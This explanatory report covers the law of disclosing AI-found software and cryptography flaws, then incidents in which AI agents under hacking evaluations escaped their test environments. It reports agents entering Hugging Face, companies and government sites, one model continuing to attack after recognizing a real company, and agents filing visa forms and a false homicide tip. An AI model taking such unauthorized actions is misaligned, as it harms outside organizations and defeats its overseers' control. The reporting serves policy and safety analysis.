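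The audits carried little legal risk because PHP is open source and had no digital lock to break. The 2015 Act was in force in October, so it protected the researchers when they privately reported the flaws to the maintainers. It also protected maintainers who warned web hosts before the release.

The Act's immunity would not cover a person who received the report in confidence and leaked it against the sender's terms. But a plaintiff would still need a claim, such as breach of contract. Open-source projects often rely on trust rather than signed agreements, so the only consequence for the leaker might be exclusion from the next early warning.

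After the fixes came out, the main legal risk shifted to people checking which websites were still vulnerable. A volunteer can probably lawfully read the PHP version number that a hospital's server sends to every visitor. If she instead uses the flaw to run a harmless command, she has run code on someone else's computer without permission, and the hospital could spend more than $5,000 investigating. The researcher with the decoys avoided this problem by owning the servers that attackers broke into.

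### Deadlines when the fixes fall behind

Most maintainers face a growing queue of reports rather than one emergency. By early November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of its findings. US law generally sets no time limit for fixing a flaw or keeping it secret, so the timing usually depends on the policy of whoever found it.

Suppose Ines maintains a file-compression library alone, working ten hours a week. A lab sends her 30 serious findings, and each takes her four hours to check and fix. She needs 12 weeks, which just fits within the customary 90 days. Anthropic will apply a 30-day limit to serious flaws reported from January 2027. Under that limit, she would have time to fix about ten, and the lab could publish the other 20. If the lab sends a good patch with each finding and she needs only an hour to review it, she can finish all 30 in three weeks.

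The shorter deadline is reasonable if the patches are good and the findings are real, because false alarms also take up Ines's time. A lab could send her the ten worst flaws first and start the deadline period for the others later.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline, which gives Ines more time but also lets a slow company leave its customers uninformed for months. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began trying a compromise in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected, but it normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details.

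A lab that keeps to its published deadline can show that it treats everyone alike, but an injured user could still sue for negligence and argue that 30 days was unreasonably short for a one-person project. The user would also have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, which is far from certain.

### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

None of these deadlines suits a mathematical weakness in encryption, because no single maintainer can fix it and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another. A June 2026 order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption and until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

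The labs told the government first, in private talks that began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

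The NSA then reportedly asked the labs to pause. It also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that all three companies paused. One source dates Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab complied.

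On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. The statement did not mention a pause.

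Anthropic handled another set of results much more openly. On November 16, it sent several outside cryptographers its findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. These cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members advise researchers on disclosure, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). The government also saw the results early.

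Anthropic published its findings on November 30, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. The group found that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already impractical. It recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption. Because CIRG had two weeks to review the findings privately, the public got an independent opinion along with the news. Outsiders have no similar way to judge the weaknesses that the labs are keeping secret.

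The 2015 Act probably covers a weakness in encryption that protects real systems. If a lab told the NSA about such a weakness before telling CISA, the Act would not shield it from lawsuits over its report to the NSA, although few people would have grounds to sue.

Antitrust law could also matter if the labs agreed among themselves to stop work. An agency's request does not by itself exempt competitors from the Sherman Act, so each lab would be wise to answer the NSA separately.

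### Powers that could stop publication

A safe harbor removes penalties for sharing but does not give anyone a right to publish against a government's wishes. The 2015 Act permits sharing despite other laws, but no court appears to have tested that permission against a secrecy order.

| Power | When it applies | Effect on a lab's own discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Someone sends controlled software or technical information abroad, or gives it to a foreign national | May require a license for private sharing; the rules exempt most published information |
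| Patent secrecy order | An inventor applies for a patent, and officials find that disclosure would harm national security | Bans disclosure for up to a year, renewably; no effect if nobody applies for a patent |
| Classification | The government owns, produces or controls the information | Usually none, unless the lab did the work for the government |
| Security clearance | A researcher agrees to secrecy in return for access to classified information | Can bind the researcher for life and require government review before publication |

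Export rules can restrict a private email more than a public paper. Researchers can generally send an unpublished manuscript to foreign reviewers if they intend to publish it, so a lab can have outside experts check its work first. A lab that intends to keep an attack secret cannot rely on that exception, and may need a license to send working attack software to a trusted cryptographer in the Netherlands. A separate exception in the rules on hacking tools lets people share certain technical information with whoever is fixing a vulnerability, but it may not cover all code-breaking software.

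Patent secrecy orders are easier to avoid, because a lab that publishes a mathematical attack has little reason to seek a patent, and pure mathematics is difficult to patent. In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after protests.

Whether the government can classify a lab's research depends on how closely the two work together. The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 does not let officials classify a private company's research merely because they find it alarming. But a lab that does the research under an NSA contract, or mixes it with the agency's secret material, could lose control over publication. The reported plan for a small team to work closely with the NSA could therefore have legal consequences even if the lab joined voluntarily.

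### Bernstein and the First Amendment

The main American precedent for publishing cryptography is a lawsuit that Daniel Bernstein filed against the State Department in 1995. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it, but the State Department treated the program as a weapon that needed an export license.

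In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The panel treated source code as expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. The rules gave officials too much discretion over licenses, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not provide for adequate court review.

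Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the original panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never decided the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed that the government may regulate what code does when national security is at stake.

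A lab that published an attack on encryption in current use would also be in a different position from Bernstein, whose program protected messages. The government could argue that strangers would use the lab's code to read bank records. That argument would be stronger against a ready-to-run program than against a paper proving that an attack is possible.

Even then, the government would have a difficult case. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority looked for direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A lab could quote the agencies' own assurance on December 2 that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The government would have a stronger case if it had evidence that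 publishing a particular method would let criminals break a system within weeks.

No court needs to decide these questions while the labs stay silent voluntarily. But a request for silence can become unlawful if officials back it with threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, so a lab might fear that refusing the NSA would delay its next product. The lab would still have to prove a threat, which OpenAI would struggle to do after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions.

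### Whether to slow the research

According to Geo News, the NSA is considering measures that go further than a pause, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The clearance proposal could affect publication most. A researcher without a clearance can rely on the First Amendment, but accepting one brings duties of secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review. Labs also employ many foreign experts, who might have to leave the work or get exemptions. One of Reuters' sources warned that some could be barred from seeing their own research.

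*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause may only let adversaries find the same weaknesses first. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

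Intelligence officials reasonably reply that China might steal unfinished work from an American lab. A pause leaves less to steal, and it may also prevent a discovery that defenders have no time to respond to, since replacing encryption takes years.

The choice depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If those estimates are right, a pause gives agencies very little extra time compared with the years they have to replace their encryption. It could give them more if the work needs computing power that only American labs have.

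Goldwasser's case is strongest for research on the new standards. The attack on HAWK ended its candidacy but didn't harm users, because nobody relied on the scheme yet. If a pause also covered tests of the new standards, a similar weakness could go unnoticed until banks and hospitals had installed them. The government could reduce that risk by letting labs keep testing the new standards while they withhold working attacks on the old ones.

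## Break-ins by AI models during testing

In a series of incidents that became public from July 2026, AI models entered systems belonging to outsiders while AI companies were testing how well the models could hack. The companies ran most of these tests in environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. Nobody chose the targets, unlike in the PHP and HAWK studies, where the researchers chose what to examine.

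Labs run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For the tests, they often switch off the filters that would block hacking in the public version, because those filters would hide what the model can do. Safety then depends mostly on the test environment.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The AI Incident Database credits Hugging Face with detecting and containing the intrusion, which the company announced on July 16. At that point, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model it used.

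OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the test. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, later reported that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to a blog post by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT (2026) on AI agent regulation).

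OpenAI's technical report describes earlier problems with agents. In May, they used an internal software system to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised the same system, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. These events are relevant to liability because they show what OpenAI's staff could have known before July 11.

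### The four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By July 24, it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. On July 27, it notified Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, and the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. It published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

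Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company knew until the review. In the most damaging of the three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, code that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted.

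Anthropic found the fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. By September 9, when Anthropic disclosed the case, it had notified everyone affected by the four cases. It had also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

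Anthropic's September account was more critical of the models than its July one. In July, it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs, and that their reasoning had been biased toward continuing. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so others could check.

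### Government websites and other cases

The UK AI Security Institute, like Anthropic, had trouble testing Mythos 5. On August 4, the Institute reported that the model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI voluntarily reported that agents had probed Epoch's website, which is less serious than entering it.

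Other incidents involved governments. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) cites an October 9 New York Times report that Anthropic agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website and sent Philadelphia police a fake homicide tip. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts one application in May and 19 in August, and reports that officials had processed none of them when the filings came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

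The visa filings don't fit anti-hacking law well, because anyone may use a public application form. Laws against false statements to the government and false police reports seem to fit better, but they generally apply only if a person knew the statement was false. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known that the agents were sending anything.

### Which disclosures were voluntary

A disclosure is most clearly voluntary when the company could have kept quiet without much risk that anyone would find out.

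| Disclosure | What outsiders knew beforehand | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 21 | Hugging Face had announced the break-in, but not whose model did it | Partly |
| Anthropic's first three cases, July 30 | The two organizations it had reached had noticed nothing | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 4 | The Institute was reporting on its own test | Yes |
| Anthropic's fourth case, September 9 | METR was about to review related transcripts | Yes, though METR might have found it |
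| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Epoch was reporting on its own website | Yes |

OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining the break-in on July 21, because Hugging Face might otherwise have taken much longer to trace the agents. But the break-in was already public and under investigation. Meta and Google confirmed their cases, but it is unclear whether they would have published them unprompted. The same doubt applies to the visa filings.

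Labs now have less freedom to stay silent. Cross reports that, in response to the visa filings, the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional".

### Whose intent counts

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents by October 13, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. The main obstacle is that offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intent or knowledge.

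A model can't be a defendant, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, but a company can be, and it is usually responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. An AI agent isn't an employee in this sense, because the law of agency concerns people and organizations. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, classes computer programs as tools of whoever uses them. On that view, a prosecutor has to find criminal intent in the staff who wrote the prompt, built the environment or approved the test, and can't rely on the model's reasoning about whether its target is real.

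In its August ruling on Perplexity's agent, the Ninth Circuit treated the customer who sets the task as the one accessing the website. This may help a prosecutor, because the lab sets the task in a safety test, and a court could therefore find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. The court would still have to find that someone at OpenAI intended that access.

The closest precedent is probably the first famous case under the Act, that of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student. In 1988 he released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into computers without permission, even though he hadn't meant to do damage. The labs, however, meant their models to break into test machines that they were allowed to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers a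 guilty intent from the planned victim to the actual one, but a plan to attack your own machines involves no guilty intent that could be transferred.

Prosecutors might also try to combine what different employees knew. If one engineer at OpenAI knew about the trouble in May and another approved the test in July, neither may have understood the full danger. In a 1987 banking case, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up employees' knowledge, but courts have been reluctant to attribute to a company an intent that no single employee had.

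If a lab learns that a test environment is connected to the internet and runs the same hacking test again without fixing the problem, a jury could conclude that the lab accepted the break-ins as part of the plan. Anthropic therefore protected itself as well as potential victims when it stopped its tests on July 23.

### Recklessness or negligence

A reckless person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, while a negligent person doesn't notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Based on the published facts, Anthropic's misconfiguration looks like negligence, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

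Anthropic's own account would help someone trying to prove it, because the company lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts more carefully. In deciding whether a precaution was reasonable, courts sometimes compare its cost with the likelihood and size of the harm. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but checking an environment once protects every run that uses it. A check that takes an engineer two days would be hard to call too expensive for tests in which a model tries to hack for 10 hours or more.

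A plaintiff could also argue that Anthropic was reckless because it knew it was testing a reckless model. Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, and it had described milder forms of this behavior in earlier reports on its models. The company would answer that this was why it tested the model in an environment it believed was closed.

The case for recklessness looks stronger against OpenAI because of the trouble in May and early July. If the managers who approved the July test knew that agents had already compromised an internal system, they knowingly took a risk. If the reports went no further than a maintenance team that saw only an outage, the failure looks more like negligence. OpenAI can also point out that its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used an open connection.

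Even recklessness may not be enough for a federal hacking charge, however. The Act's reckless damage offense requires intentional access, so it doesn't cover a tester who recklessly risked a model getting out but did not intend it to enter anyone's system.

### Claims by the company entered

A company whose systems a model enters would find it easier to sue than a prosecutor would to convict. The company could probably show the $5,000 loss that a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires, since investigating thousands of automated actions is expensive. But it would also have to prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent.

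Negligence fits the facts better because it requires only carelessness. But many states, including California, generally don't let someone sue a stranger in negligence for purely financial harm, and the cost of an investigation may count as purely financial. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model deleted records, so their owner has a better argument that it lost property, though courts have not agreed on whether data is property for this purpose.

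If a lab has an account with the company its model broke into, and the terms forbid break-ins, the company can sue for breach of contract, usually without having to prove intent or carelessness. But the lab may have no contract with the company, as with the security firm that Mythos 5 reached by accident.

Product liability, which Senator Hawley favors, can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It has traditionally applied to products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. Several of the models in these incidents were unreleased, so a lab could argue that they were not yet products. A plaintiff might do better to compare hacking tests to blasting with dynamite, which is so dangerous that whoever does it must pay for the damage regardless of fault, although courts have applied that rule to few activities.

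Anthropic's tests also raise the question of who should pay for any damage. The company wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this was a promise about repairs, not an admission of legal liability. An injured company could sue both Anthropic and Irregular and leave them to split the damages.

### Why good-faith policies fit badly

The labs could accurately say they were doing safety research, but the Justice Department's charging policy covers only work done "solely" to find or fix security flaws. OpenAI wasn't testing Hugging Face's security. Its agents were trying to complete an evaluation and could reach Hugging Face's systems.

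The requirement to design the work to avoid harm fits somewhat better, because a closed environment is a sensible design. But the design may not have been adequate if nobody checked the connection.

Company promises fit even less well, because they depend on testers keeping to the listed systems and stopping when they see other people's data. A lab that runs an agent overnight with nobody watching relies on the agent to follow those rules, and Anthropic's models were inconsistent about stopping. Its internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

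These policies are based largely on a person's purpose, because purpose distinguishes a researcher from a thief who uses the same methods. In an accidental break-in, everyone may agree that the purpose was harmless, so a policy for testers would have to be based on their precautions instead: who checked the environment, who was watching, and how quickly they stopped and warned the victim.

The 2015 Act was in force when Anthropic warned the organizations, so it probably protects the company from lawsuits over technical details in the warnings, but not from lawsuits over the break-ins.

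### The Senate push for liability

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley as saying that if a recklessly made product does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

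The next day, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Early reports disagree on whether they had formally introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse described it as planned in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main terms:

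- An operator is liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knows, or should know, that its agent is able to hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general can bring cases against both.

A lab that tests its own model is both developer and operator. The operator rule would be hard to use against it, since few testers know that an agent will break out. The developer rule is far stricter. Every frontier lab knows that its models can hack, because it measures this, so a case would depend almost entirely on whether the lab's precautions were reasonable. A jury could convict a developer for conduct that is only negligent, although Hawley had described the plan as covering reckless design.

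The developer rule could also apply to developers outside the big labs. A student who publishes an agent that searches for vulnerabilities knows that it can hack, and 葉's summary mentions no exception for security research.

The best argument for liability is that a lab benefits from fast testing while a stranger suffers much of the harm from a break-in. If the lab had to pay for that harm, it would have more reason to spend two days checking an environment. The incidents support this argument, since the precautions Anthropic lists as missed were all ordinary. Murphy wants executives to face prison as well. On the other side, Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China.

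Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that criminal law had a place but that the need to prove intent could limit it. LaCasse reports that Ohm also suggested a new right for consumers to sue over cyberattacks by AI agents, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where an attack causes death or serious physical injury. The strict liability rule would cover an attack that killed a patient by shutting down a ventilator, but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

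Other bills would work through civil courts alone. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal product-liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House bill, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

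### The effect on looking and telling

The main drawback of heavier liability is that labs may stop looking for old incidents, or stop publishing what they find. Anthropic's July review found break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. If its lawyers had expected criminal charges, they might have advised a smaller search, conducted under legal privilege, with no published results. They would almost certainly have objected to disclosing that Opus 4.7 recognized a real company and kept attacking it.

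One lab's silence would also affect other labs. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and without it Anthropic's tests might have continued with the connection open.

A lab that must compensate the victim of a break-in can have a financial incentive to conceal it. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $200,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will trace it to the lab if the lab keeps quiet. The lab pays $200,000 if it confesses, but on average only $20,000 if it doesn't. Raising the compensation increases both figures proportionally, so silence remains ten times cheaper. To make confession cheaper, the law would need to impose an extra penalty of more than $1.8 million on labs caught concealing a break-in, or reduce what labs owe if they come forward.

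Labs do care about more than money, and supporters of liability give several reasons they would still look for break-ins and disclose them. Hugging Face caught its intruders without OpenAI's help, so a lab that stays silent risks being found out. If a lab suspects its tests are reaching real systems and deliberately avoids checking, a court may treat it as if it knew. And Anthropic published its findings even though they exposed it to negligence claims. But Anthropic's decision shows only that it would disclose under present law, where a criminal conviction is unlikely. The developer rule in the Hawley–Murphy bill also wouldn't give labs much reason to search old transcripts, because liability would depend on whether they knew the agent could hack, not whether they knew it had.

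Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. This rule lets Anthropic tighten its tests without fear that the changes will count against it, but it doesn't normally protect a published account of what went wrong.

Civil liability for the victim's losses, with a much larger penalty for concealment, would keep most of the benefit the senators want while discouraging disclosure less. If the lab owed compensation regardless of fault, frankly describing its mistakes would also hurt it less in court. Criminal penalties make more sense for a lab that knows its agents are reaching real systems and runs the test again anyway.

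## Limits on enforcement for companies that report voluntarily

Agencies can also encourage disclosure by promising leniency to companies that come forward. Such a promise matters most where no law requires a report, as with nearly every AI break-in so far.

### What companies must report

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior. They mention a bill that would require developers to report such behavior, including attempts to evade human oversight. For now, the duties come from a few states, the European Union, and general rules on securities and data breaches. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the AI-specific rules, which make up the first four rows of this table.

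| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
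| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company considers material to investors | Four business days |
| State data breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four events:

- Someone gets at, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury.
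- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

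California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion in the state's definition. The deception clause comes closest to applying because it doesn't require an injury. But an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. Even if the agents had, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception also showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

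Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout has clearly met the states' definition. New York and Illinois will therefore get faster reports than California, but not many more. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) says California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

The EU's threshold is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may therefore have been investigated because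 of a report it didn't have to make. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably conclude that making a short voluntary report is worse than not reporting.

Companies that report voluntarily also decide when to report. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

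Even a mandatory report gives the company that files it limited protection. SB 53's reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts reports from public-records requests but doesn't stop the state attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to report.

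### The task force's demand and its later advice

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force initially told companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for those that didn't, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog. Without a reporting law, the government would have had to rely on other laws to impose those consequences. The FTC, for example, can pursue a company that deceives customers by concealing known security weaknesses.

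At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed letting banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). Emergent reports that officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The officials reportedly thought that the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage sharing. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

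Companies that report attacks on themselves have a very different claim to leniency from companies that report harm they caused. A bank that reports a break-in on its own network is mostly a victim, although it may have neglected its security, whereas a lab that reports that its own AI agent broke into the bank caused the harm. Leniency for the bank does the public little harm, but leniency for the lab may leave the bank as the only party pressing the lab to improve.

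The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, also described progress on national standards for how AI developers report incidents. These standards could become binding in California through SB 53, which lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal requirements, but failing to meet them would violate California law.

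### The December memorandum

On December 7, four days before the 2015 Act's sunset, the White House issued a presidential memorandum on voluntary reporting. It requires agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, then take whatever lawful steps are needed to encourage companies to share information with the government and each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

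According to the Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), the memorandum covers both companies and individuals that find a vulnerability or incident and voluntarily report it to help repair or prevent damage. This includes incidents that no law requires them to disclose. The Justice Department could respond by widening its policy on good-faith research. That would help independent researchers more than leniency from regulators, because regulators seldom pursue them.

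A company that reports a vulnerability is still responsible for fixing it and strengthening its defenses (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). It must also deal with the incident and prevent a repeat. A water company that reports a flaw in its controls but leaves it open for six months would therefore have no good claim to leniency.

Early accounts differ on what the 12 months refer to. Stan writes that agencies are to spend the next 12 months encouraging reporting. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the memorandum covers the next year. But 정 treats 12 months as the agencies' deadline for preparing their measures.

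Stan's reading is more likely, because an order to review policies "immediately" fits poorly with a year-long deadline, and in November the task force had reportedly advised agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months. On this reading, the period is how long agencies should make the effort. It doesn't give every company a year of protection, because an agency first has to adopt a measure and can set its own conditions and end date. A company that reports in December 2026 should check what the relevant agency has promised so far.

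The reports also allow for two kinds of protection. An agency could promise not to use a voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it, or it could promise not to penalize the company for the incident at all, however the agency learned of it. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in under the first promise, a regulator could still have acted against OpenAI based on Hugging Face's own account. Under the second, the regulator could not have penalized OpenAI for the break-in. Stan describes both kinds without distinguishing them, and agencies may well differ in which they choose.

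### Who can still act against the company

The memorandum can't replace the 2015 Act's immunity from lawsuits or its antitrust exemption, although The News International presents it as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the Act. A president can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion, but only a statute, or a valid regulation under one, can take away a person's right to sue or override state law.

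Suppose the FTC has promised not to penalize companies that report voluntarily. Then, in February 2027, an agent from the imaginary lab Alder escapes from a test and copies the records of 300 employees from a payroll company in Chicago. Alder discovers this the next morning and reports it to CISA.

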